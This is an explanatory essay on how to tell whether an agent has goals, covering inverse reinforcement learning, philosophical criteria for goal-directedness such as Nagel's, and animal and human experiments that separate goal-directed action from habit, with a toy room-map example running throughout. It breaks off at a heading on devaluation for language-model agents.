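Even if we assume that an agent is a planner, its choices are consistent with many different rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in 2000 as part of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer sees a policy and tries to recover the reward it maximises. They pointed out that a reward of 0 everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

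On the map, suppose the observer knows that each step costs 1 point but not what the dishes are worth. Call their values f and w. The decisive choice is in room 4, where the agent walks three steps to F instead of one step to W. This shows that

f − 3 > w − 1, so f > w + 2

and the agent's choices in the other rooms add nothing. Values of 10 and 6 fit, but so do 100 and 6. Even −5 and −10 fit, since an agent that loses a point at every step would still want to end the run quickly at the less unpleasant dish. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This gives the observer a definite answer, but the agent's behaviour doesn't show that it is the right one.

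In a 2018 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered an observer who doesn't know how well the agent plans. They split a policy into a reward and a decision procedure that turns the reward into actions. Three different descriptions of the agent on the map produce the same policy. The agent could be perfectly rational and want the food. It could be perfectly irrational and hate the food, always choosing the worst actions by its own standard. Or it could ignore rewards and perform these five moves, as the table agent does.

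Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest description doesn't rule out the degenerate ones, because they are about as simple as any description could be. For example, it takes only two minus signs to turn a description of a rational agent that wants food into one of an irrational agent that hates it. They concluded that an observer of human behaviour needs further assumptions about how people's choices relate to what they want, which neither the behaviour nor a preference for simplicity can supply.

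The observer can learn more by choosing the agent's environments. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved in 2016 that an observer who can design the effects of an agent's actions can recover its reward except for the unit and zero point, which behaviour cannot determine. They also proved that the number of experiments needed grows only slowly with the size of the problem and the precision required.

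On the map, the observer could lengthen the passage from room 3 to dish F and start the planner in room 4. With one extra step, the planner still goes to F, but with three it goes to W, so the observer knows that F is worth between 3 and 5 points more than W. If the difference could be anything up to a thousand points, halving the range with each test would find it to within about a point in about ten tests. But adding 100 points to both dishes would not change the planner's choice in any of these tests.

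Amin and Singh assume that the agent chooses optimally in each new environment. The want-driven agent doesn't, and would go to dish F even if the passage were a thousand steps long. An observer who took it for a planner would conclude that it valued F at least 1,001 points more than W.

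## Which marks of goal-directed behaviour have philosophers proposed?

Every policy fits some utility function, so finding one that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent has a goal. From the 1940s onwards, philosophers and scientists looked for a narrower criterion, a pattern of behaviour that distinguishes goal-directed systems from others. They wanted a pattern that applied equally to falcons, kidneys and guided missiles and could be described without mentioning minds or intentions.

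### Feedback

The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow made an early attempt in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They classified behaviour by comparing an object's inputs with its outputs, leaving aside its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, such as hitting a target. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock doesn't, because its hands don't move towards any particular final position.

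They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between the system's present state and its goal determines what the system does next, so that the gap tends to shrink. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological in this sense, because it happens too fast for the snake to correct it on the way.

The recording on the map is like the snake, since nothing that happens after the first step affects its later movements. The planner and the want-driven agent both register which room they are in, and each step brings them closer to dish F. Only the planner compares its position with the dish's, but an observer who sees only inputs and outputs would say that both are reducing an error.

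Feedback doesn't guarantee success. Rosenblueth and his co-authors describe a machine that chases a moving light but overcorrects, swinging more widely each time until it misses. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

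### Nagel's three conditions

Other writers described the behaviour itself in more detail. Richard Braithwaite's 1953 account centred on reaching one end from many starting points. Ernest Nagel discussed such accounts in 1961 and defended a version with three conditions in lectures in 1977. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, and Patrick Suppes, in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, both summarise them.

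- Plasticity: the system can reach the outcome by different paths and from different starting points.
- Persistence: if something disturbs the system, changes within the system compensate and keep it on course.
- Independence: the variables that control the process can vary independently of one another within their normal range.

Nagel's example is the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. He used persistence to exclude the knee-jerk reflex. He took the independence condition, which he called orthogonality, from Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and used it to exclude systems that reach an end through a simple physical law.

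A thermostat set to 20 degrees meets all three conditions. It can warm a room from 12 degrees or from 16. If someone opens a window, the heating runs longer. No law of nature makes a heater come on when a room is cold, and an electrician could wire it to do the opposite.

A ball in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever we release it and rolls back if we nudge it, so it seems both plastic and persistent. But the force that brings it back is not independent of its position, because gravity and the shape of the bowl fix that force at every point.

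The want-driven agent on the map reaches dish F from all five rooms, even if someone pushes it off its route. Its choice of door is also physically independent of its room, because a designer could have given it other wants. If pushes are the only disturbances, it meets Nagel's conditions for having dish F as a goal, although it never wants anything beyond the next step.

| System and outcome | Plasticity | Persistence | Independence |
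|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, room at 20 degrees | yes | yes, if a window opens | yes |
| Ball, bottom of the bowl | yes | apparently, if nudged | no |
| Recording, dish F | no | no | yes |
| Want-driven agent, dish F | yes | after a push, but not if door 2–3 is locked | yes |
| Planner, dish F | yes | in both cases | yes |

The result depends on the range of disturbances. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a disturbance as something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate for it. Locking a door that the agent would never use is therefore not a disturbance. When the agent starts in room 1 and one door is locked, only a lock on door 1–2 or door 2–3 disturbs its route and still leaves a way to F. The planner gets around either lock. The want-driven agent gets stuck at door 2–3 if that door is locked. If door 1–2 is locked, its scores for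 waiting and for going to room 4 are equal, so the result depends on how it breaks ties.

Persistence and plasticity can therefore come in degrees. Lee and McShea have proposed that biologists treat both as quantities to measure in real organisms.

### Systems that only settle

The independence condition excludes the ball, but it depends on how much we know. Suppes (2012) points out in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel counted variables as independent if no known law of nature connects them, and accepted that this made the condition relative to the science of the time. Nagel had already noted in 1961 that people before Newton thought of falling bodies and rising smoke as moving towards their natural places, and so as goal-directed. He left open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

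Without some such condition, anything that settles down would have a goal. Mathematicians call a state that a system tends towards from a range of starting conditions an attractor. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama object that if every attractor were a goal, no system could fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal. The main goal of every living thing would then be to die, and the want-driven agent stuck behind the locked door would have the goal of standing in room 2.

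The AI researcher Alex Flint has proposed a definition of optimisation that is closer to the idea of an attractor. On his definition, a system optimises if it tends to move into a small set of target states from a much wider set of starting states, called the basin, even when something disturbs it on the way. The ball meets this definition, with the bottom of the bowl as its target and the inside as its basin. This doesn't imply that the ball has a goal, because Flint is defining optimisation and not what it is to have a goal.

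On the map, the target is dish F, and the planner and the want-driven agent have the same basin when all the doors are open. If we add the same five rooms with door 2–3 locked, the planner reaches F from all ten starting points. The want-driven agent reaches it from eight, because it gets stuck if it starts in room 1 or room 2 with the door locked. The planner therefore has a wider basin under the definition, but the definition doesn't explain why. A table agent with entries for both buildings would have the same basin as the planner.

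### Goals that are never reached

The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1963 that accounts like Braithwaite's rely on past successes. An observer watches a kind of system reach an outcome by various routes and concludes that the outcome is its goal. But some systems have goals they never reach. The machine that keeps overshooting the light is one example, and Okasha mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up.

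A defender of the account could stop requiring success, but then it becomes unclear which goal the system has. In Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. Its behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also the goal of catching a bird.

Successful behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way. Every run to dish F that starts in another room passes through room 3, so the planner is as plastic and persistent about reaching room 3 as about reaching the dish. An observer could tell these two goals apart by adding a door from room 5 straight to F. A planner starting in room 5 would then skip room 3.

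Biologists can do something similar with real organisms. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that experiments with artificial light show the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them at a steady level. He distinguished this goal from the behaviour's function, which he took to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be safety from predators. In either case, changing the light separates the light level from the benefit, although the two normally vary together.

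### What the system would have done

If the cat's actual behaviour doesn't settle its goal, its behaviour in other circumstances might. Andrew Woodfield considered this reply in 1976. No mouse appeared, but if one had, the cat would have chased it and kept chasing it when it ran. A claim about what would have happened if things had been different is called a counterfactual.

Tugby argues that counterfactual definitions of goals fail in the same way as counterfactual definitions of dispositions. A disposition is a property such as fragility or solubility, which a thing can have without ever showing it. On the simplest such definition, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would respond that way when stimulated. For example, a wire is live if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. Philosophers have found three kinds of counterexample to these definitions,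 and Tugby finds or adapts a matching case for each from the literature on goals.

| Counterexample | Case about a disposition | Case about a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fink, which removes the property at the moment of the test | A device cuts the power as soon as anything touches a live wire | The cat's owner offers it salmon just as the mouse appears, and it loses interest in the mouse |
| Antidote, which leaves the property in place but blocks the result | Boron rods prevent a chain reaction in a pile of uranium | A bird of prey tries to kill, but shadows cast by its prey disorientate it |
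| Mimicker, which produces the result without the property | A foam dish isn't fragile, but someone who hates the noise it makes tears it up whenever anything strikes it | The cat is waiting for a mouse, but it would also go after a bowl of cream |

David Lewis tried to repair the definition of dispositions in 1997 by adding that the thing must keep the internal properties behind its disposition for long enough to respond. If we likewise require the cat to keep its interest in the mouse, the salmon is no longer a problem. But the shadows and the cream still are, because neither changes anything inside the cat beforehand.

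Woodfield suggested saying that the system would have reached its goal if there had been no obstacles. We then have to say what counts as an obstacle, and a complete list would never end. If we instead define an obstacle as anything that stops the system from reaching the outcome, we have said only that the system would reach the outcome unless something stopped it, which is true of everything.

The want-driven agent shows that examples of mimicry needn't be contrived. Both this agent and the planner would still have reached dish F if they had started in room 5, but only the planner would have gone round if door 2–3 had been locked. Some planners would fail this test too. Lowell Nissen described a person who really wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock. A planner that gave up as easily would stop at door 2–3, even though it had been heading for the food.

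These counterexamples are a bigger problem for the definitions than for the tests. Few wires have a device that cuts the power when the wire is touched, so touching a wire with a meter is still a good way to check whether it is live. Manley and Wasserman proposed in 2008 that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Applied to goals, this would allow for occasional exceptions such as the salmon or the discouraging lock, although someone would still have to choose the cases and the proportion.

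Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property, or power, that explains why the counterfactuals are true, though he does not claim to have proved that a counterfactual definition is impossible. His suggestion answers Scheffler's objection, because a system can be directed at a goal it never reaches, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. But if a power needs only a little plasticity and persistence to count as goal-directed, nearly every power will count. Tugby is also unsure whether the account covers goals that are impossible to achieve. An observer would still have to look for the power in what the system does or in how it works.

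### The digger wasp

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young and carries it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp brought it back to the entrance and went in alone again. He repeated this forty times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in.

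Whether this wasp was persistent depends on the outcome we choose. She was very persistent about getting the cricket to the entrance, but she didn't adjust her behaviour to get it into the burrow while Fabre kept interfering. A table with two entries could produce the same behaviour: on arriving with a cricket, inspect the burrow; on finding the cricket at the entrance after an inspection, drag it in.

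Repetition alone doesn't rule out a goal. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish someone who knocks several times to get an answer from a faulty washing machine that keeps running the same programme. If something could enter the burrow while the wasp was fetching the cricket, it would make sense for her to check it again. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) notes that wasps sometimes have ecological or practical reasons to repeat the visit.

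Fabre also tested wasps of the same species in a second colony. After two or three trials, one wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, in another place, he found wasps that were fooled every time. The wasps in the second colony cannot have been following the two-entry table, because they acted differently when they met the same situation again. They needed some trace of the earlier trials, though a simple counter would have been enough.

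Most people who know the story have heard only about the forty repetitions. Keijzer traced this version to a 1963 book about the brain by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Wooldridge's likely source was *The Science of Life*, a survey of biology from 1931. The same paragraph reports that two other naturalists, the Peckhams, tried the test on an American *Sphex*, which dragged her prey straight in after several trials. Wooldridge left out this result and Fabre's name, so his readers could not easily check the story.

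Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter then made Wooldridge's version famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent. Keijzer traced the experiments up to 1985 and found that the results had always been mixed. Many wasps stopped repeating the inspection after a few trials. Some did behave as the story describes, but the story is poor evidence that digger wasps in general are rigid, let alone insects.

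### Fact, bias or heuristic

People can also make the opposite mistake of seeing planning where there is none. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which hunt by making detours around obstacles, even when this means losing sight of their prey. Experiments show that the spiders choose each direction by a rule of thumb based on whether they can see horizontal lines, although they seem to study the ground and plan a route before setting out.

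Okasha asks whether statements about goals in biology report facts, express a human bias or serve as useful fictions. He distinguishes three uses of these statements. Biologists apply them to processes of every kind, from a tadpole's growth to a salmon's journey home. Researchers who study animal behaviour use them to claim that an animal has its goal in mind. Evolutionary biologists also write as if organisms were trying to survive and reproduce, as when they say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they won't live.

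He is most doubtful about the broadest use. We can learn how a tadpole becomes a frog without learning anything about how a salmon finds its stream. Psychologists have found that from an early age people tend to see purpose where there is none, so perhaps these processes have nothing in common except the reaction they produce in us. Plasticity and persistence don't unite them either, because people often give up on their goals.

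Okasha thinks goal-directedness is an objective feature only if goal-directed systems share some internal feature. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought they shared an evolved program. Nagel had objected that nobody observes such a program when judging that an animal has a goal. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a system goal-directed with how we can tell. He still rejects Mayr's program, because genes respond too much to their surroundings to be a fixed set of instructions. His preferred candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour.

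By this standard, only the planner has dish F as its goal throughout the route. The standard is harder to apply to simple systems, and Tugby doubts that they literally contain representations. Okasha sees no reason to deny that some animals act from representations if humans do, but he doesn't expect any behavioural test to settle every case.

Barandiaran and Rama also focus on behaviour but require more than Nagel did. The goal must shape the action from the start, so someone who happens to find a 50-euro note while walking down the street was not walking towards it. During the action, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. Afterwards, it must move on to something else if it succeeded, or adjust, try another way or give up in favour of a different goal if it failed. An agent need not do all of this on every occasion, but it must be ready to.

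The want-driven agent does not pass this test, because failing at the locked door doesn't change what it does next. A thermostat probably wouldn't pass either. In Barandiaran and Rama's account, an agent's goals belong to a network of interdependent habits that sustain the agent, so a failure has consequences for the agent itself.

Their main example is a mistake that infants make at about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama interpret this as a failure to coordinate a practised movement with the goal of finding the toy, not as a sign that the infant has no goal. In one experiment, researchers moved infants to the other side of the table after the trials at A, which put B on the side where A had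 been. The infants went the same way as before and found the toy, so finding or missing the toy doesn't show whether an infant has a goal.

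## How do psychologists tell goal-directed actions from habits?

Psychologists who study animal learning call an action goal-directed if it depends on both the agent's knowledge that the action causes an outcome and the outcome's current value to the agent. These criteria come from Anthony Dickinson, whose experiments on rats shaped the field. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture notes, compares the two criteria to a belief and a desire. Someone meets both if they pour water because they want a friend's glass to be full and believe that pouring will fill it.

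On this account, a habit is a link between a stimulus and an action. Each time a person sees an empty glass, pours, and gets a reward, the link gets stronger, until seeing an empty glass is enough to make them pour. Because the link depends only on past rewards, it stays the same if the person stops wanting the outcome or if the action stops producing it. The table agent on the map works the same way.

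In the lecture notes, a habitual action still counts as directed at its outcome, because the link would not exist if the action had never brought a reward. By that standard, the table agent is directed at dish F. Dickinson's criteria are stricter and closer to what it means to have a final goal. Unlike Nagel's plasticity and persistence, they concern the inside of the agent, but experimenters can still test them because each predicts what the agent will do after a particular change.

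### Making the food worthless

In outcome devaluation, experimenters first train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they make the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill of them or making it feel sick after eating them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any food.

If pressing still produced pellets during the test, each press would have an unpleasant result, which would weaken even a pure habit. Without pellets, the rat can respond to their new effect only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets now make it sick. In the map example, the agents' first response to the spoilt dish was informative for the same reason.

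Psychologists use the term "extinction" for a test without reward, because the trained action gradually dies out. All the rats press less as the test goes on, so the experimenters have to compare groups. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one they earned by pressing a lever and one that arrived whatever they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. Both groups had learned to dislike a food, so a general effect of the treatment could not explain a difference between them.

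Rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed the lever less, both when they got the two foods on separate days and, in another experiment, when the foods alternated within each session. Later tests confirmed that the aversions to the two foods were about equally strong. Rats that disliked the lever food still pressed a little, and Adams and Dickinson suspected that this remaining pressing was habit. One animal's pressing can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual.

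*Stimulus control of habits* describes a more recent version. The experimenters put each rat in an empty cage with 15 grams of sugar pellets for half an hour, then injected it with either lithium chloride, which causes nausea, or, in the control group, salt solution. After three days of this, they tested the rats first without pellets and then with them. The second test was to check that the treated rats would press less once pellets arrived. Without it, a rat that kept pressing in the first test might have done so because the injections had not put it off the pellets.

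The result of a devaluation test also depends on which outcome the experimenters devalue. Suppose room 2 on the map began to smell so bad that the want-driven agent no longer wanted to be there. It would stop taking the door to room 2, because it chooses doors by where they lead, but the table agent would keep taking it. The want-driven agent therefore meets both of Dickinson's criteria for being in room 2, though it doesn't meet them for dish F until it is in room 3.

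### How practice can produce a habit

In 1982, Christopher Adams found that practice can remove a rat's sensitivity to devaluation. After he made the food unpleasant, rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever pressed it less, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food. Someone who watched only the training would have seen both groups press a lever and eat the pellets.

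Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when an animal stops experiencing a connection between how fast it presses and how much food it gets, rather than after a certain number of presses. A rat that is still learning presses at varying speeds and finds that more pressing brings more food. A practised rat presses steadily, so it no longer experiences this connection. If he was right, a training schedule on which pressing speed makes little difference to the amount of food should also produce habits quickly, and limited training on such schedules does favour habits.

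Suppose a pellet becomes available after an unpredictable wait averaging 30 seconds, and a rat's next press collects it. Pressing ten times a minute earns almost as many pellets as pressing fifty times. If the rat instead has to press a set number of times for each pellet, pressing twice as fast earns twice as many. Rats trained on the schedule with waits are more likely to keep pressing after the pellets are devalued.

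Long training doesn't always produce a habit, even in rats. Rescorla and Colwill reported this in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (1985). In 2010, Kosaki and Dickinson showed that rats that can choose between two responses during training stay goal-directed even after long training. This fits Dickinson's explanation, since a rat that keeps switching between responses keeps finding out what each one does.

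### Breaking the link between action and food

Contingency degradation changes whether an action produces food, without making the food less attractive. In the mild version, experimenters give a rat free pellets so often that it gains nothing by pressing a lever. *The three principles of action* describes a harsher version, in which pressing the lever stops the food from arriving. A goal-directed rat should stop pressing, while a rat acting from habit should continue.

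New learning is harder to exclude from this test than from devaluation, because a rat has to experience the new arrangement to find out about it. In the harsher version, that experience would gradually weaken a habit too, because pressing no longer brings a reward. Experimenters therefore have to look at how quickly the rats adjust, or give them a short test without food afterward.

### Hunger and the value of food

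Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that whether a goal-directed rat works harder for food when it is hungry depends on what it has eaten before, and in what state. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment that Balleine published in 1992. He trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never had before, and then tested them without food. Rats that he had made hungry for the test pressed no more than the others. But rats that had already eaten one of the new foods while hungry changed how much they pressed.

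Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that making hungry rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. After long training, this experience stopped making a difference. In a final study, however, rats that had more of it did adjust their pressing despite the long training. Apparently the training had made their pressing harder to change, but the food's value could still influence it.

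A rat can therefore act on what it knows about an outcome but still use an old value for it. Suppose the planner on the map has eaten from dish F only when hungry, and has recorded its value as 10. If the planner is now full, the food may be worth nothing to it, but it will still plan a route to F, so it would fail a devaluation test even though it plans. Filling a rat up on a different food might not avoid this problem, but letting it eat its fill of the same pellets does, because it then learns what they are worth to it when it is full.

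### Attempts to produce habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the effect of long training in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn chocolate sweets or corn chips, on one day or on three days in a row. They then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and went back to the keys for a test without rewards. Participants who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

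de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce a habit by training people for longer. Two of the five were close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

| Task | Shorter training | Longer training | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a mild shock | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | 74 |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | 72 |
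| Press a key to win coins | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | 43 |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses | 64 |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses | 51 |

In the shock experiment, participants wore electrodes on both wrists, and a cue on the left or right of a screen signaled which wrist was about to receive a shock. After training, the experimenters disconnected one wrist. On average, participants cut their responses to that wrist's cue by 74% and to the other cue by only 2%. The noise experiment worked the same way with earphones, and participants cut their responses by 79% for the ear that was now safe but not at all for the other. In the coin experiment, participants learned of a stock market crash that had made some coins worth less than nothing, and they mostly stopped pressing for those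 coins.

More training made no reliable difference in any of the five experiments. The noise experiment came closest to showing one, but the participants with the most training were, if anything, better at adjusting than those with a medium amount. In the coin experiment, participants did almost equally well with the cues they had practised for three days and those they had practised for one.

Both replications of Tricomi's experiment differed from the original in small ways that could matter. de Wit and colleagues told participants every day that they didn't have to keep pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day, which was two days before the test for the longer-trained group and the day of the test for the shorter-trained group. Her participants also lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have stressed them. Three days may also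 be too short to form a habit. In a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite, people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, and some took as long as 254.

In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues ran a larger experiment in four laboratories, following a plan they had registered in advance. They found no overall effect of the amount of training. In an analysis outside the main test, longer training seemed to produce habits in participants who reported less stress. Later experiments would need to confirm this, because researchers who compare enough subgroups will often find a difference by chance.

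Longer training did produce habits in a newer experiment. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people who used a phone app designed as a game became less sensitive to devaluation the longer they trained. The most engaged users were more likely to stay goal-directed, although they practised more and collected more rewards. Changing the test has not helped so far. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that contingency degradation did not reveal new habits in people either.

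People do seem to have habits outside the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave stale popcorn to people in a cinema. People who reported a stronger habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it. In a meeting room, the strength of the habit made no such difference. The surroundings seem to have triggered the eating, as the sight of room 1 triggers the table agent's first step.

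The laboratory failures weaken one common use of the devaluation test, which is to infer a strong habit when someone keeps working for a worthless outcome. That person may instead have an ordinary habit and little ability to overrule it with a goal. In a 2011 experiment by Claire Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did. They had also learned less about which response earned which outcome. De Wit and colleagues think weak goal-directed control explains these results better than strong habits do, because the test seems to measure mainly goal-directed control.

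### Learning with and without a model

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan gave the distinction a mathematical form in 2005. They proposed that the brain has a model-based system and a model-free one. A model-based learner stores which states follow from which actions, and what they are worth, and searches ahead through them. The planner on the map does this. A model-free learner stores only an estimate of the total reward each action will bring. It corrects the estimate every time it acts:

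new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast a model-free learner learns. Suppose α is ½ and the learner has learned the original map. In room 1, its estimate for going to room 2 is 7. If someone spoils dish F without its knowledge, it walks to the dish and receives −1 where it expected 9. Its estimate for that last step falls from 9 to 4. The estimates in rooms 1 and 2 don't change on this run, because the agent used them before it found the spoiled dish. The estimate in room 1 will fall only after several more runs, so the agent fails a devaluation test. Telling it that the food is worthless would not help, since its estimates don't record which dish they came from.

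The 2005 theory also explains why practice might produce habits. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain follows whichever system is less uncertain. Early in training, a model makes better use of a few experiences than stored estimates do. After a great deal of training, the stored estimates are reliable, while searching ahead still takes effort and can go wrong. This would explain why Adams's rats stopped responding to devaluation after 500 rewards. *Human and Rodent Homologies in Action Control* (Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) gives the theory some support by linking the two kinds of learning to corresponding brain networks in rats and people. The weak effect of practice in the human experiments is harder to reconcile with the theory.

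### The two-step task

Devaluation lets the experimenter see each participant respond to a change only once. In 2011, Daw and colleagues published a task that lets the experimenter see this hundreds of times. A participant chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a green screen on 70% of trials and to a blue screen on 30%, and B does the reverse. On each screen, the participant makes another choice and either wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning change slowly, so participants benefit from continuing to learn throughout the task.

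Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly lands on the blue screen, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A, because choosing A ended in a win. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because it has learned that the blue screen is worth reaching and it knows that B usually leads there.

| Result of choosing A | Model-free learner leans towards | Planner leans towards |
|---|---|---|
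| green screen (usual), win | A | A |
| blue screen (rare), win | A | B |
| green screen (usual), no win | B | B |
| blue screen (rare), no win | B | A |

The participants' choices showed both patterns at once. Daw and colleagues concluded that people combine the two kinds of learning. Many researchers have since used the task to measure how much a person relies on each.

If the two-step task measures the same thing as devaluation, people who look like planners in one should look like planners in the other. de Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people with stronger signs of model-based learning did adjust better after devaluation. But signs of model-free learning were unrelated to how people did in the devaluation test, although a stronger habit system should have made them worse. In an exploratory analysis from the phone app study, by contrast, model-free learning was associated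 with goal-directed behaviour in the game, and model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed behaviour nor habits. The two-step task may be useful for studying planning, but it is a doubtful measure of habit.

### Habits that imitate planning

Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a model-free learner can produce the planner's pattern in the two-step task. It needs only a richer description of its state. Suppose that, at the start of each trial, the learner's state includes which screen it saw last time and whether it won there. This makes four states, and ordinary trial and error can teach it what to do in each:

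- After a win on green or a loss on blue, choose A.
- After a win on blue or a loss on green, choose B.

These entries match the planner's column in every row of the table. The learner never works out which screen a symbol leads to. It has only found that choosing B after a win on blue tends to be rewarded. Akam and colleagues simulated learners of this kind, and the learners' behaviour still looked model-based under analyses more sophisticated than comparing one trial with the next. They also simulated an agent that guessed which screen was currently better and had a fixed first choice for each guess.

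Unlike the table agent with 64,000 entries, this learner fills in its own table, and it needs only four entries. It needs a lot of practice, so an animal that performs the task for weeks has more opportunity to learn the rule than a person who reads the instructions and does it once. Akam and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless changes to the task could make even a simple model-free learner look like a planner, although adjusting the analysis can correct this.

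Experiments on planning in animals face a similar doubt. Orangutans, bonobos and ravens have passed tests in which they had to choose or keep an object they would need later. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, a simulated learner reproduced the main patterns in two of these studies, one on the apes and one on ravens. A state that tends to lead to food gains a value of its own, without the learner searching ahead. An animal that learns this way could come to prefer holding a tool, just as the want-driven agent prefers being in room 2. The paper concludes only that associative learning remains a possible explanation of the results.

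### Storing what usually follows

Even an animal that responds to devaluation need not be searching through possible futures. de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, discuss accounts in which thinking of a goal brings to mind the action that has produced it before. If the rat has lost its appetite for pellets and no longer thinks of getting them, nothing prompts it to press. de Wit and Dickinson contrast these accounts with others in which the animal starts from its available actions and considers what each would produce.

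The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, is a more exact example. It is a store of which states usually follow each state. For each state s, the agent records how many times it expects to visit every other state from there on, if it goes on behaving as it has so far. It then calculates

value of s = the sum, over all later states, of expected visits × current reward

On the original map, the record for room 1 contains one visit each to room 2, room 3 and dish F, and none to dish W. Three steps at −1 each and a dish worth 10 give a value of 7. The agent learns these expected visits by trial and error, much as a model-free learner learns its estimates.

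Such an agent can pass the rats' devaluation test. It has recorded that pressing the lever leads to pellets. Once it knows that pellets make it sick, it multiplies the expected pellets by their new value and stops pressing. It doesn't need to run a search or try the lever again first.

Spoiling dish F on the map is a harder test. In room 1, the agent replaces F's 10 points with 0 and compares the doors. Going through room 2 now scores −3, because it takes three steps to reach a dish worth nothing. Going through room 4 scores −4, because the record for room 4 lists rooms 5 and 3 and then dish F. The agent compiled this record when F was the better dish and the agent always walked away from W, so its stored route from room 4 never passes W. Since −3 is better than −4, the agent goes through room 2 and continues to F. The planner goes to W and earns 4.

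If we start the same agent in room 4, it does take W. That dish is only one step away, so the agent compares 5 points for W with −3 for its stored route. An observer would think it was a planner after testing it only in room 4, or the want-driven agent after testing it only in room 1.

The successor representation also works poorly when the connections between states change. If someone locks door 2–3, the record for room 2 still predicts room 3 and the dish until the agent relearns it through experience. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this weakness to test whether people store such predictions. Participants first learned that one starting point led through a middle stage to a large reward, and that another led through a different middle stage to a small one. They then saw only the middle stages and what followed them. In one condition, the two rewards had been swapped. In another,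 the rewards stayed where they were, but each middle stage now led to the end point that the other had led to before.

After either change, the starting point that had been better was now worse. A planner would reverse its preference equally in both conditions. A purely model-free learner would not reverse its preference in either condition, because it had not been back to the starting points. An agent that relied on a successor representation would reverse its preference only when the rewards had changed places. The participants changed their preferences in both conditions, but more when the rewards had moved than when the connections had. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people use stored predictions like those in a successor representation, probably alongside some planning.

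Successor representations make it harder to define a habit. An agent that uses one responds to the current value of an outcome and has knowledge of what its actions lead to, so it comes close to meeting Dickinson's criteria for goal-directed action. But part of that knowledge is a record of routes it took before, and the agent keeps following those routes when they no longer make sense.

### Devaluation for language-model agents

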